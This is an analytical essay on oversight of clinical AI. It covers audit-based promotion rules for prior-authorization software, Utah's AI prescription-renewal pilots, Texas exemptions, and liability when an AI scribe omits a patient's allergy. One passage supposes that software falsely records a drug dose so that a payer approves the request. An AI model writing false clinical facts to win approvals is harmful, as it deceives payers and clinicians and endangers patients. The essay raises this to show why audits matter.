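| Joan's adalimumab | Include the highest tolerable dose of methotrexate | Infection, or weeks of untreated arthritis | Why she takes only 15 mg | Split check |
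| Spinal surgery for pain | Leave the payer much discretion | Surgical complications | Whether other treatments have failed | Full check |

### How many clean audits a promotion needs

Suppose auditors check n randomly chosen requests and find no errors. If the true error rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

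The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If 300 audited requests contain no errors, the clinic can claim with 95% confidence that its error rate is below about 1%. With one error, it would need about 474 audited requests to make the same claim, and with two errors, about 630.

The clinic should count every audit since the last change to the software. Software that gets 1% of requests wrong has about a 5% chance of passing a 300-case test. If the clinic could discard the failures and start again, the software would eventually pass without improving.

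This calculation also assumes that auditors catch every error. If they miss two thirds, as the physicians in Biro's experiment did, 300 clean audits support only an error rate below 3%, and the clinic would need 900 to support a rate below 1%. Planting errors among the audited requests would show how many the auditors miss.

An auditor who compared Joan's original request with her record would find no error, because the vomiting was missing from both. In at least some audits, the auditor should therefore also check the visit recording, if the clinic still has it, or ask the patient.

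### A thousand categories

A clinic that deals with 20 payers and 50 procedures has 1,000 payer-procedure categories. At 300 audits per category, it would need 300,000 audits, which would take 25,000 hours at five minutes each. If the clinic has ten physicians who each file 40 requests a week, it files about 20,800 a year and would have to audit every request for more than 14 years. Many payers would have changed their criteria by then.

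This is even less practical for rare requests. A category with one request a week would take nearly six years to reach 300, so the clinic has to pool results from different categories.

It can do this most safely for individual lines. Copying a member number is much the same task whether the patient needs a brain scan or adalimumab, so checking member numbers on scan requests also provides evidence about adalimumab requests. Four lines in Joan's request require only access to records. Auditing each kind of line 300 times would take 1,200 checks, however many payers the clinic deals with.

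However, small error rates in individual lines add up over a whole request, so the clinic would need more checks per line or would also have to audit complete requests.

Audit results are harder to pool for the task of matching a patient's record to a payer's criteria. Checks on how well the AI applies one insurer's methotrexate rule provide little evidence of how well it applies another's if the wording differs. Clinics that use the same software could share audits of the same payer policy, though differences in their record-keeping could affect the error rate.

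### A rule for promotion and demotion

A clinic could start with a rule like this:

- Promotion: a category moves up one level after 300 audited requests in its pool, at least 30 of them from the category itself, without a serious error. A serious error is one that could change the patient's treatment or the payer's decision.
- Demotion: a category moves down one level after one serious error, or after two minor errors in 100 audited requests.
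- Change: after an update to the model or the payer's criteria, affected categories return to a split check, or stay at a more cautious level, until new audits support promotion.

Thirty clean audits from one category rule out an error rate above about 10% in that category. That is a weak guarantee, so high-stakes categories should require more audits.

After promotion, people see only a sample of the requests. If the true error rate is 2%, the chance that an audit of 100 requests finds nothing wrong is

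0.98^100 ≈ 0.13

or about 13%. At 1,000 requests a month, about 20 flawed requests would go out in a month when the audit looked perfect. The chance of missing the problem entirely in two consecutive audits is less than 2%, but by then about 40 flawed requests would have gone out.

| True error rate | Chance of finding at least one error in 100 requests | Chance of finding at least two |
|---|---|---|
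| 0.5% | 39% | 9% |
| 1% | 63% | 26% |
| 2% | 87% | 60% |
| 5% | 99% | 96% |

If a single error triggered demotion, software with a 0.5% error rate would lose its level in four out of ten audits. Always requiring two errors would let software with a 2% error rate keep its level just as often. Treating serious and minor errors differently is a compromise between these rules. The clinic should tolerate some unnecessary demotions, because each takes staff a few minutes per request, while a missed fault can harm patients.

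### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah is testing graduated autonomy on prescriptions. Since January 2026, Doctronic has used AI there to renew prescriptions for chronic conditions. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the process. The patient photographs the pill bottle or an old label, and the software checks a prescribing database for a more recent prescription. It then asks the patient about side effects, other drugs, allergies and recent tests. If the answers conflict or the case looks complicated, it refers the patient to a physician.

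The agreement covers 192 drugs and excludes controlled substances. Neither of Joan's arthritis drugs is on the list.

Under the agreement, physicians review renewals for the first 250 patients in total before the prescriptions go out. A *JAMA Health Forum* commentary, *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), also gives the number as 250 patients. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026), citing Politico, instead reported that physicians would review the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class.

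The agreement sorts the drugs into nine groups, so 250 prescriptions in each group would make 2,250. With 250 patients in total and 192 drugs, the average is about 1.3 patients per drug. Even if all 250 renewals were perfect, they would support only the claim that the overall error rate is below 1.2%, and would show almost nothing about any particular drug.

For the next 1,000 patients, physicians review every renewal after it has gone out. After that, they review 5% to 10% of renewals each month. If Doctronic handled 1,000 renewals a month and 2% of them contained errors, a 5% sample would include none of the faulty renewals in 36% of months.

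The agreement lists measures for each phase, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no numerical thresholds for moving to the next. Officials promised in the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that Doctronic must demonstrate consistent safety before each step, and that the state can modify or cancel the pilot. The lack of thresholds gives regulators flexibility but makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether a move to the next phase was justified.

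### What the first months in Utah showed

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results from the first five months. Of every 100 requests, the AI recommended renewing about 72 and referred 28 to a physician. Physicians agreed with about 66 of the 72 recommendations and wanted more information on the rest. A second physician reviewed those disagreements and agreed in about two cases that the AI had too little information to renew. Physicians considered about nine of the 28 referrals overly cautious.

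The second physician looked only at disagreements, so the second review could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. The physicians also worked for Doctronic, though the state has begun an independent review. State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical board, reports that clinicians agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with one another. That is encouraging, but two physicians can miss the same problem if both rely on the information the AI collected.

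About three months into the Doctronic pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, listed no serious safety incidents. Outside testers had found weaknesses that someone could deliberately exploit, and the state did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

In April, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked for the pilot's immediate suspension. They argued that each refill "requires reassessment and clinical decision-making", and that patients could otherwise stay on outdated treatment for months or years. Officials refused because physicians were still reviewing every renewal. That review addresses the immediate safety concern, but not the objection to the later phases, when physicians would review renewals only after they went out or not at all.

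The board's objection is stronger if the software can't see the patient's medical record. In the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), officials considered whether the pilot should require access to records from the patient's usual provider. The state's slides list improved requirements for records and continuity of care among the changes to the pilot.

Doctronic was still in its first phase seven months after launch. Fierce Healthcare describes the next phase as a check of 10% of cases, but the agreement requires physicians to check every renewal for the next 1,000 patients. If the company checked only 10%, it would lose about nine tenths of the evidence from that phase.

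Utah has since approved other pilots. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) covers four companies, including Nolla, whose AI prescribes creams and gels for acne. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) reports that physicians will review prescriptions for Nolla's first 100 patients before the prescriptions are sent. For the next 400 patients, physicians will review prescriptions weekly, after the AI has sent them. They will then review at least 10% of prescriptions each month.

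One hundred cases without an error would support only the claim that the error rate is below 3%, and the harm from an error depends on the drug. A mistaken prescription for a blood thinner, which Doctronic's software can renew, usually does more harm than one for an acne cream. August AI, which plans to renew prescriptions for long-term conditions, needs written approval from regulators before it reduces human oversight. This is a useful safeguard because reaching a set number of patients isn't enough to reduce oversight automatically.

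### Texas exempts physicians with high approval rates

Texas reduces review for individual physicians instead of software. According to the Texas Department of Insurance's *FAQ on preauthorization exemptions*, an insurer must exempt a physician from prior authorization for a particular service if the physician submitted at least five eligible requests for it over 12 months and the insurer approved at least 90% of them. Joan would have needed no authorization if her rheumatologist had held such an exemption for adalimumab and the law covered her plan.

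Five requests is a very small sample. A physician whose requests deserve approval only 80% of the time still has a 33% chance of five approvals in a row. A physician with a true rate of 95% has a 23% chance of failing to qualify, because a single denial among five lowers the rate to 80%.

Each exemption covers one service, one insurer and one physician or provider, so each category is well defined but contains few requests. According to the Texas Medical Association's *2025 Legislative Wrap-Up* (2025), fewer than 4% of physicians qualified under the original law, which counted requests over six months. Legislators extended this period to 12 months, effective September 2025.

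The exemption also covers only some patients. According to MDedge's *State mandated gold card programs ease prior authorization burdens offer little relief*, state-regulated insurers make up about a fifth of the Texas market. The law excludes Medicare Advantage, Medicaid and employers' self-funded plans.

Insurers can withdraw an exemption only in January, at least a year after the evaluation period. In one of the department's examples, an insurer grants an exemption based on requests up to June 2025 and can't withdraw it until January 2027. These limits protect physicians from arbitrary changes, but the delay would be too long for software, which could repeat a new fault in every request for 18 months.

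An insurer can withdraw an exemption only if it reviews a random sample of five to 20 claims and finds that fewer than 90% deserved approval, according to MedCity News. Even with a sample of 20, a physician 80% of whose claims deserve approval would keep the exemption about 21% of the time.

### A vendor's readiness score

Insight Health sells software that sets the level of review for each prior authorization request. Soni (2026) explains in *AI prior authorization automation* that the software compares the clinic's documents with the payer's criteria and calculates a readiness score. If the score is 95% or higher, the software submits the request automatically. If minor information is missing, a staff member adds it, and if an important clinical detail is unclear, the clinician gets a short questionnaire.

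This design sends each problem to someone who can solve it. But a readiness score of 95% measures how well the documents match the payer's criteria, not the probability that the request is true. A false sentence in a signed note can match those criteria perfectly. Soni doesn't report how often automatically submitted requests contain errors, and describes the company's goals for speed and approvals as pilot-stage targets.

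The company claims that its document software extracts data with "up to 99.5% accuracy". If a request contained ten extracted fields, each independently correct 99.5% of the time, about 5% of requests would contain at least one error. Staff check the low-confidence fields, which should help, but the clinic would still need to audit the high-confidence fields for errors.

| Scheme | Evidence needed for less review | What the decision covers | How review returns |
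|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic in Utah | Reviews for 250 patients, then 1,000 more, with no numerical threshold | All the listed drugs together | The state can change or end the pilot, and the software refers difficult cases |
| Texas exemptions | At least five requests, 90% approved | One service, insurer and physician or provider | The insurer can withdraw the exemption in January |
| Insight Health | Readiness score of 95% | One request | A lower score sends the request to a person |

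A clinic could combine the strongest parts of these schemes: Utah's gradual reduction in review, Texas's narrow categories and Insight Health's check on each request.

### What Epic and the federal rule automate

Most clinics still have little of this automation. In August 2026, Epic, which makes electronic health records, was introducing a tool that immediately shows clinicians whether a procedure needs authorization. Axios' *Insurer reviews get an automation boost* reports that the tool launched with data from UnitedHealthcare, Aetna and Network Health, while another 16 insurers were testing it. It does not yet assemble the evidence of medical necessity or submit the request, so it automates only part of the retrieval level.

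It also depends on insurers to supply accurate information. Epic repeats the query as the patient gets closer to treatment, which should catch some late changes. Ryan Bohochik, who works on the product, expects that AI will eventually pull the required details from the record and leave only the hardest cases for human review.

Epic's tool follows from a 2024 federal rule, CMS-0057-F. According to Soni, the rule requires Medicare Advantage, Medicaid, the Children's Health Insurance Program and plans on the federal insurance marketplace to build standard electronic connections, generally by 1 January 2027. A clinic's software can use these connections to check whether a service needs authorization and what documents the payer requires, send the request and receive the answer.

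Since January 2026, Medicare Advantage, Medicaid and the Children's Health Insurance Program have had to answer standard prior authorization requests within seven calendar days and urgent ones within 72 hours. Every payer covered by the rule must also give a specific reason for each denial.

The rule does not cover drugs or commercial employer plans, so it would not have helped Joan get adalimumab. It also governs how requests are sent without addressing how carefully clinicians check them, so inaccurate requests will arrive faster too.

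Electronic requests can save money without reducing clinical review. Soni cites an industry index that puts a clinic's labour cost at $12.88 for a manual request and $5.38 for a fully electronic one. At 40 requests a week per physician, the difference is $300 a week. In the same index, only 40% of authorizations by medical plans were fully electronic, so many clinics could save time by replacing faxes before they consider removing a clinician's check.

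### Approval does not prove that a request was true

A payer can approve a false request, so approvals, which Texas counts and vendors like to advertise, don't show that a request was accurate. Joan's payer denied her actual request, which was true but incomplete. It would probably have approved adalimumab at once if the software had falsely written that she took 20 mg of methotrexate for three months. Under a promotion rule based on approvals, that false request would have counted in the software's favor.

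Audits should compare requests with the patient's record, and sometimes with the visit itself. Approval rates are still useful as a warning. If a payer suddenly denies more requests in one category, the software may be using outdated criteria or leaving something out.

### When payers change criteria or vendors change models

Three hundred clean requests under last year's criteria don't show that software can apply this year's. The federal connections should make changes in criteria easier to manage for the services they cover, because software could compare a payer's current requirements with the version used in the audits. Any difference would return the category to a split check. But the comparison wouldn't detect a payer interpreting the same words more strictly, so the clinic would still need to watch its denials.

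Updates to the AI model create a similar problem. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals after physicians found some referrals too cautious. This could help patients who were delayed unnecessarily, but the first months' results would no longer describe the system in use. In TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* (2026), Michelle Mello warns of "scope creep", in which vendors significantly change a system after its adoption with less scrutiny than it originally received.

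A clinic can treat each new version of the model as a new product. It can first run the old audited requests through the update, which takes little work because auditors have already recorded the right answers. It also needs to test the update on new requests, because the vendor may have tuned the model on the old ones.

This only works if vendors announce their updates and don't make them too often. If a vendor changes its model every month and a category has 20 requests a week, the clinic can't collect 300 new audits before the next change. The clinic should then insist on a fixed version, pool the results carefully, or leave the category at a split check.

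### Rare errors in pooled results

Pooling categories can hide a serious problem in a small one. Suppose a clinic pools 100 equally common categories and audits three requests from each. The software makes no errors in 99 of them but gets 10% of requests wrong in the last one. The overall error rate is only 0.1%, so the claim "below 1%" is true. But the chance that all three audits in the bad category find no errors is 0.9^3, or about 73%.

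The promotion rule's minimum of 30 audits per category would reduce that chance to about 4%. Categories too rare to reach 30 audits should stay at a more cautious level. At most clinics, a few common types of request could then move to sampled audits, while hundreds of unusual types would still get human review.

Errors can also cluster in particular groups of patients. Suppose 2% of a clinic's requests are for patients who speak through an interpreter, and the software gets 20% of those requests wrong. An audit of 300 requests would include about six from these patients, and would miss the problem about a quarter of the time. Auditors could check more of these patients' requests, but only if someone thought to look at that group.

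Some serious errors are too rare for audits to measure. A clinic would need about 30,000 clean audits to show that software copies the wrong tuberculosis result less than once in 10,000 requests. Joan's rheumatologist should therefore keep opening her laboratory report, which takes less than a minute, even after 300 clean audits.

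## Who answers when a signed note harms a patient

Some serious errors will get past both the signer and the auditors, and eventually one will harm a patient. Suppose it happens to Neil Farrow, who is invented, like Joan. At a visit about his knee, Neil tells his family physician that a penicillin from his dentist made his throat swell. The AI scribe leaves this out of the draft. The physician signs the note that evening along with 23 others, and because the clinic's software updates Neil's allergy list from signed notes, the allergy isn't added.

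Two months later, a colleague at the same clinic treats Neil for a chest infection. The colleague reads the note, sees no allergy listed and prescribes Augmentin, which Neil doesn't recognize as a penicillin. Neil takes it and spends three days in intensive care.

The health system that employs both clinicians chose the scribe, schedules 24 patients a day for each clinician, and sets no time aside for checking drafts. Nine days before Neil's visit, the vendor updated its model, and the new version more often omits remarks unrelated to the main complaint. The vendor's contract disclaims liability and requires clinicians to review all output.

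### Four ways to answer for an error

"Who is responsible?" can mean several things, and each has its own test:

| Kind of answerability | What it asks about Neil's physician | Who decides | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral responsibility | Did the physician act wrongly, given what they could know and control? | Neil, colleagues, the physician's own conscience | Blame, guilt, an apology |
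| Professional discipline | Did the physician breach the duties that come with a licence? | The state medical board | A reprimand, or limits on the licence |
| Malpractice liability | Did the physician's negligence cause the injury? | A court, or lawyers who settle | Compensation |
| Duty to explain and repair | Can the physician tell Neil what happened and stop it happening again? | Whoever Neil complains to | An explanation, a corrected record, a repaired scribe |

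Moral blame, legal liability and the ability to fix the problem don't always fall on the same party. Neil might forgive a physician who signed 24 notes at the end of a long day, but a court could still find that physician negligent. An insurer could pay Neil without anyone telling him why the allergy was missing. The vendor might owe him nothing legally, even though only the vendor can repair the model.

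*Artificial intelligence in clinical decision‐making*, a paper on personal moral responsibility, points out that a lawsuit can harm clinicians personally and professionally even when their employer pays the compensation. It adds that professional regulators can remove bad clinicians, while software developers face no comparable regulation.

### The argument for holding the signer alone responsible

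The argument runs as follows:

1. The physician had the authority to correct the draft or refuse to sign it.
2. The physician could have known about the omission, having heard Neil mention the allergy.
3. The physician was best placed to prevent the error.
4. Whoever had the authority, the knowledge and the best opportunity to prevent an error should answer for it alone.
5. The physician alone should therefore answer for Neil's injury.

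The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the boards that license and discipline American physicians, comes close to this view. Its *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (2024) calls the physician "ultimately responsible for the use of AI" and accountable for any harm. Physicians must still check that AI-made records are accurate, and will probably have to answer for patients harmed by inaccurate ones. Poor record-keeping was already the basis for 6% of the boards' disciplinary actions from 2015 to 2019. The World Medical Association similarly holds that the physician keeps ultimate clinical responsibility even when a team treats the patient.

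FSMB's report is not binding, as JD Supra notes, but FSMB's member boards can discipline physicians. The boards regulate physicians and not the tools physicians use, so they can't discipline anyone else involved in Neil's case and would have no power over the scribe's vendor even if they found a serious fault in the scribe. The phrase "ultimately responsible" therefore partly describes the limits of the boards' authority. FSMB also expects hospitals and others that select AI tools for clinical decisions to educate physicians about the tools, share reports on their performance and review them regularly, which is hard to reconcile with the word "alone".

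### The cheapest cost avoider

The claim that the signer was best placed to prevent the error has a well-known basis in legal theory. American courts have traditionally judged negligence by a test named after the judge Learned Hand. Under this test, someone is negligent if they skip a precaution when

cost of the precaution < probability of harm × size of the harm

Suppose missing allergies cause one $200,000 injury in every 100,000 notes, an expected harm of $2 per note. A 15-second check that the allergies are complete costs 50 cents if the physician's time costs $120 an hour. The check is clearly worthwhile if it catches every omission. If physicians notice only a third of omissions, roughly the catch rate in Biro's experiment, the check prevents about 67 cents of harm per note, still slightly more than it costs.

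In *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts* (1972), the law professors Guido Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff proposed a test that spares the court this calculation. The court asks only which party was in the best position to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of avoiding them, and to act on the result. That party, the "cheapest cost avoider", pays for the accident even if it was not negligent. Neil's physician seems to fit this description, because one added sentence would have kept Neil out of intensive care.

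In the same article, Calabresi and Hirschoff also give reasons to look beyond the physician. They explain that if a $100 safety device prevents ten similar accidents, avoiding each one costs only $10. A vendor can likewise spread the cost of a precaution over many notes. If it spent $250,000 testing its update for missing allergies before using it on 2.5 million notes, the testing would cost ten cents per note, a fifth as much as the physician's check.

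According to Calabresi and Hirschoff, the court has to weigh the parties' relative advantages when the party best placed to compare the costs is not the one best placed to act. Neil's physician could have corrected this note but had no way to know that the new version dropped more allergies than the old one. The vendor, which had never met Neil, could have measured that difference.

The colleague may have had the easiest precaution, which was to ask the patient, "Have you ever reacted to an antibiotic?" The question takes a few seconds and is necessary only before prescribing one. So even if Neil considers only the two clinicians, it isn't obvious that the one who signed the note should answer for the harm alone.

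### What the employer and the vendor controlled

The physician had the authority to correct Neil's note but not to shorten the day's patient list, postpone the model update or choose another scribe. Topaz, Peltonen and Zhang warn in *Beyond human ears* (2025) that health care organizations may respond to modest time savings by expecting clinicians to see more patients. An employer that does this takes away time clinicians need to check the notes, even though it relies on those checks for safety.

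How much this excuses the physician depends partly on whether they could have stopped using the scribe. Kaiser Permanente told HealthDay that it does not require its clinicians to use AI. If Neil's physician had the same choice, they bear more of the responsibility for relying on the scribe. But a clinician with 24 patients a day may not have time to write every note without the scribe, even if they are allowed to.

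The claim that the physician could have known about the allergy is weaker than it appears, because Neil mentioned it only once, hours before the physician read the draft. Reviewers often miss errors even when they are looking for them, and the scribe gave no warning. Jennifer Geetter, a health care lawyer, told Healthcare Dive that a human scribe would be more comfortable asking about something unclear, while an AI scribe resolves the ambiguity without alerting the clinician.

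The employer and the vendor didn't know about Neil's allergy, and the physician knew more about his case than they did. But the two organizations knew more than the physician about the overall risk. They could have known that clinicians would miss some omissions, because such misses are predictable across thousands of notes a day, even though nobody can tell which patient will be harmed.

The premises therefore support holding the physician responsible, along with the employer and the vendor. The employer alone controlled the schedule, the vendor alone controlled the model, and each could have reduced the risk at a reasonable cost.

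### Moral crumple zones

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that people who operate automated systems can absorb blame, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. After an accident, the public blames the nearest operator, who had limited control, and the technology keeps its good reputation.

One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, and newspapers reported "human error". But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in a key tank. The operators had to infer it from the level in another tank, which stayed full, so they misjudged it. Managers had also ignored a recurring problem with clogged filters.

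Her account of aircraft autopilots is closer to Neil's case. Under the certification rules she describes, an autopilot counts as working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the pilot then fails to cope, the pilot is the only part of the system that can have malfunctioned. A scribe contract that requires clinicians to review all output has much the same effect, because the vendor can treat every missed error as a failure of review, however many errors the scribe makes.

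Elish also discusses a case in which the operators were not blamed. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses because of a software error. The technicians could detect the fault only when patients complained of pain. By the time the accidents became public, nearly two years after the first overdose, investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer.

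Neil's physician had more power to prevent harm than those technicians did, because the draft was on the screen and the physician had heard the missing fact. The idea of a crumple zone explains why people might blame the physician too much, but it doesn't show that the physician deserves no blame. Elish limits her claim to how the public perceives blame, not legal liability, though she thinks such perceptions can influence official investigations.

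### Liability sinks

Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024) fear that clinicians will absorb legal liability for AI recommendations that they can't fully understand and had no part in designing. Their British paper, *Clinicians risk becoming ‘liability sinks’ for artificial intelligence*, compares the clinician to a heat sink, a part that draws unwanted heat away from a machine.

A sensible lawyer sues over what the doctor did, even if the software contributed more to the injury. Under English law, a patient can prove a clinician's negligence more easily and cheaply than a defect in software. The employer must generally pay for an employee's negligence at work, so the patient also knows that the defendant has money.

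Lawton and colleagues were writing about AI that gives treatment advice, such as when a patient with diabetes should start insulin. A clinician may not know why the software gave that advice, but Neil's physician did not need to understand language models to notice a missing allergy. Lawton and colleagues accept that clinicians should be more comfortable taking liability for decisions where they have "genuine understanding and agency". Their objection is therefore weaker for visit notes than for treatment advice, but it is stronger again for an authorization letter that software assembles from years of records the signer has never read.

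They also describe clinicians as possible "second victims", who can suffer depression, anxiety or post-traumatic stress after an error. Clinicians often cope by learning from what went wrong. If nobody can explain to Neil's physician why the scribe dropped the allergy, the physician may learn nothing except to stop using the scribe.

### When nobody answers

A serious drawback of sharing responsibility is that Neil may get no answer from anyone, because each party has a partial excuse. The vendor can point to the contract, the employer to the signature, the physician to the scribe, and the colleague to the note.

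The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum called this the problem of "many hands". Elish recounts that Nissenbaum used the Therac-25 as an example because so many programmers and executives helped develop it that it was hard to see which individuals were responsible. *AI in clinical documentation*, an opinion article by the physician Castro (2026), raises the same concern about AI-drafted notes and insists that a human must take responsibility for the consequences. Most of the chief medical information officers interviewed for a Becker's article said that the clinician is the final checkpoint, according to Patient Safety Learning's summary, *Who owns ambient AI documentation errors?* (2026).

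A final checkpoint is useful, but Neil also needs someone to answer his questions. One party can do that even if several share the cost. His best first contact is probably the health system, which employs both clinicians, holds the records, sets the schedules and has a contract with the vendor. It could explain the error, correct the allergy list, compensate him and then seek part of the compensation from the vendor.

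English law also lets a clinician whom a court holds liable seek a contribution from the software company under a 1978 statute, according to Lawton and colleagues. But the clinician must show that the company is also liable, which is difficult, and the contract may exclude such claims. Lawton and colleagues also discuss a proposal, which has not been adopted, for clinicians and software companies to pay into a shared insurance scheme for harm from AI.

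### How a claim could reach the hospital and the vendor

American malpractice law varies by state, but a patient must typically prove that the clinician owed a duty of care, breached it, and thereby caused an injury for which the law allows compensation. Unutzer explains in *Malpractice Risks Associated with AI Generated Clinical Notes* that courts have recognized a professional duty to keep competent records. Courts have also accepted that a bad record can cause harm, for example by leading to surgery on the wrong part of the body.

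Neil could meet these requirements. His physician owed him a competent record, a note that omits a serious drug allergy arguably falls short of that, and the colleague relied on the note. The physician's lawyer would argue that the colleague should have asked about allergies before prescribing. That may reduce the physician's share of the liability without removing it, since clinicians write notes largely so that others can rely on them.

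The health system could be liable in two ways. Vicarious liability makes an employer pay for an employee's negligence, so it requires finding a clinician at fault. Neil could also sue the health system for its own negligence. Lawton and colleagues give poor training on the AI as an example, and a schedule that left no time to check drafts might also support such a claim. The second claim matters morally as well as financially, because Neil could win it without proving that his physician was careless.

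To sue the vendor under product liability, Neil would have to identify a defect in the scribe and prove that it caused his injury. One missing sentence doesn't prove a defect, since even a good scribe makes some mistakes. Evidence that the update had doubled the number of allergies missing from notes would be far more persuasive, but the vendor probably has it.

English product law creates further obstacles. Lawton and colleagues explain that the Consumer Protection Act 1987 appears not to treat software as a product unless it comes with hardware. Courts also judge defects as of the date of supply, so a fault introduced in a later update, such as the one the vendor released nine days before Neil's visit, may not count.

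Liability may also depend on how a vendor describes its scribe. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Imaging*, a medical review, suggests that the developer should be liable when an autonomous tool fails despite correct use, but the clinician should be liable when a tool only assists. This would give vendors a reason to call their scribes assistants in contracts, whatever they promise in advertisements.

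The contract between the vendor and the health system can determine which of them ultimately pays. Neil never signed it, so it generally can't take away his right to sue the vendor. But if the health system has agreed to cover the vendor's losses, a successful claim may cost the vendor nothing and give it little reason to improve the scribe.

### The Pieces Technologies settlement

Consumer protection law can apply to a vendor before anyone can prove an injury. In September 2024, the Texas Attorney General's *Attorney General Ken Paxton Reaches Settlement in First-of-its-Kind Healthcare Generative AI Investigation* (2024) announced an agreement with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose AI summarizes hospital patients' conditions and drafts clinical notes.

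Pieces advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one per 100,000. According to WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General’s Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024), the state alleged that such claims were false, misleading or deceptive and had led four major Texas hospitals to give the company their patients' data. Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* quotes other Pieces marketing, which said the product drafts notes for doctors and nurses "so they don't have to".

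A rate that low is very hard to demonstrate. By the rule used for audits of authorization requests, reviewers would need to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors. The rate also depends on what counts as "severe", which Pieces had defined itself.

Pieces admitted no wrongdoing and, according to the law firm Troutman (2024), denied breaking the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act. In a reply quoted by Alder, the editor of The HIPAA Journal, the company said the agreement concerned only how it reported hallucination rates and made "no mention of the safety of Pieces products". It added that the industry had no standard way to classify hallucinations by severity.

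According to WilmerHale, Pieces must for five years either define any accuracy measure it advertises and explain how it calculated the measure, or have an independent auditor support the claim. It must also tell customers about known limitations, risks to patients and ways of misusing the product.

These terms would not compensate someone like Neil, but they could help his case. If a vendor discloses that its scribe often drops allergies, hospitals have a reason to check notes for missing ones, and a hospital that ignores the warning is easier to blame. A vendor that advertised near-perfect accuracy would find it harder to argue that every physician should have expected errors. The settlement decided neither point because it ended the investigation without a court ruling.

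### Court decisions and insurers' advice

Healthcare Dive reported in 2026 that there were no public malpractice cases about AI scribes. Bill Satterwhite, a physician and lawyer it interviewed, warned that this "doesn't mean there are zero", because malpractice suits often take a long time to work through the legal system. The California lawsuits over Abridge concern recording without consent, not injuries from inaccurate notes.

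Errors made by older dictation software show how a signed note might harm a patient. Topaz and colleagues describe a case in which speech recognition turned "normal vascular flow" into "no vascular flow", and the patient had an unnecessary procedure. In another case, software got the location of a tumour wrong and a surgeon operated on the wrong site.

Malpractice insurers have begun to warn clinicians about relying on AI scribes. According to Healthcare Dive, the Texas Medical Liability Trust cautions that clinicians may review notes less carefully as they get used to the software, or may assume, as Neil's physician did, that the scribe captured everything important.

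Other experts told Healthcare Dive how to reduce the risk:

- Test the scribe in a pilot, and keep auditing notes after the pilot ends.
- Approve products centrally instead of letting each clinician choose.
- Mention the scribe in consent forms.
- Treat every AI note as a draft, and set deadlines so that clinicians review it while they remember the visit.
- Train staff again whenever the vendor updates the system.
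- Use prompts in the record system to confirm medications, doses and allergies.

Neil's physician could have followed the advice to treat notes as drafts, but almost all the other precautions are the employer's job. A prompt to confirm allergies or training on the update might have prevented Neil's injury, and the physician could not have arranged either alone. If these precautions are the best way to prevent errors, the signer can't be the only person well placed to do so.

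### How the United States and Britain regulate scribes

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, but according to Topaz and colleagues, most AI scribes operate without specific FDA oversight because they often count as administrative tools. That label fits a scribe that handles appointments better than one whose notes guide prescriptions. Raj Ratwani, who studies how people use technology at the hospital system MedStar Health, told HealthDay in May 2026 that there was "no safeguard in place" to vet scribes at the federal level.

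The federal health department has separate rules for electronic health records, and it has proposed relaxing them. The proposal would drop "model cards", which tell clinicians how developers built and tested an AI tool, and requirements to test record systems on real users. But one developer's representative thinks companies would still have to run the tests and just wouldn't have to report the results.

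Supporters of the proposal argue that fewer requirements will increase competition, and officials say few clinicians used the model cards. Abridge's general counsel called the changes a "necessary modernization". The American Hospital Association wants to keep the cards, and the American College of Physicians warned that less clarity could raise liability costs. The proposal was still going through the regulatory process in May.

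If it takes effect, clinicians will have less information about the tools whose output they sign. That would weaken the case for holding the signer solely accountable, because a physician can't allow for an undisclosed weakness.

In England, NHS guidance requires a health care professional to make the final decision when AI supports it. Lawton and colleagues note that the clinician may be legally accountable for that decision. Under separate NHS England guidance from April 2025, ambient scribes that use generative AI to summarize consultations are likely to count as medical devices. Medical device status gives the manufacturer legal duties of its own, while an American vendor can avoid most such duties if its scribe counts as administrative software.

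### The records an investigation needs

Neil's signed note shows only that the allergy is missing. To find out why, an investigator needs records that the clinic or vendor may no longer have:

| Record | What it could show | Why it may be gone |
|---|---|---|
| Audio or transcript | Whether Neil mentioned the penicillin | Recordings are sensitive, and storing them creates a privacy risk |
| Original draft | Whether the scribe or the physician left the allergy out | The signed note has replaced it |
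| Edits and reading time | Whether the physician opened the draft and what they changed | The system may save only the final text |
| Model version and instructions | Whether the update caused the omission | The vendor may have replaced the old version |
| The day's schedule | How much time the physician had for review | The clinic probably still has it |

Missing records protect the clinic and the vendor more than the physician, whose signature remains when the other records are gone. If the audio is missing, the clinic can suggest that Neil never mentioned the allergy, and if the draft is missing, the vendor can suggest that the physician deleted the allergy from it.

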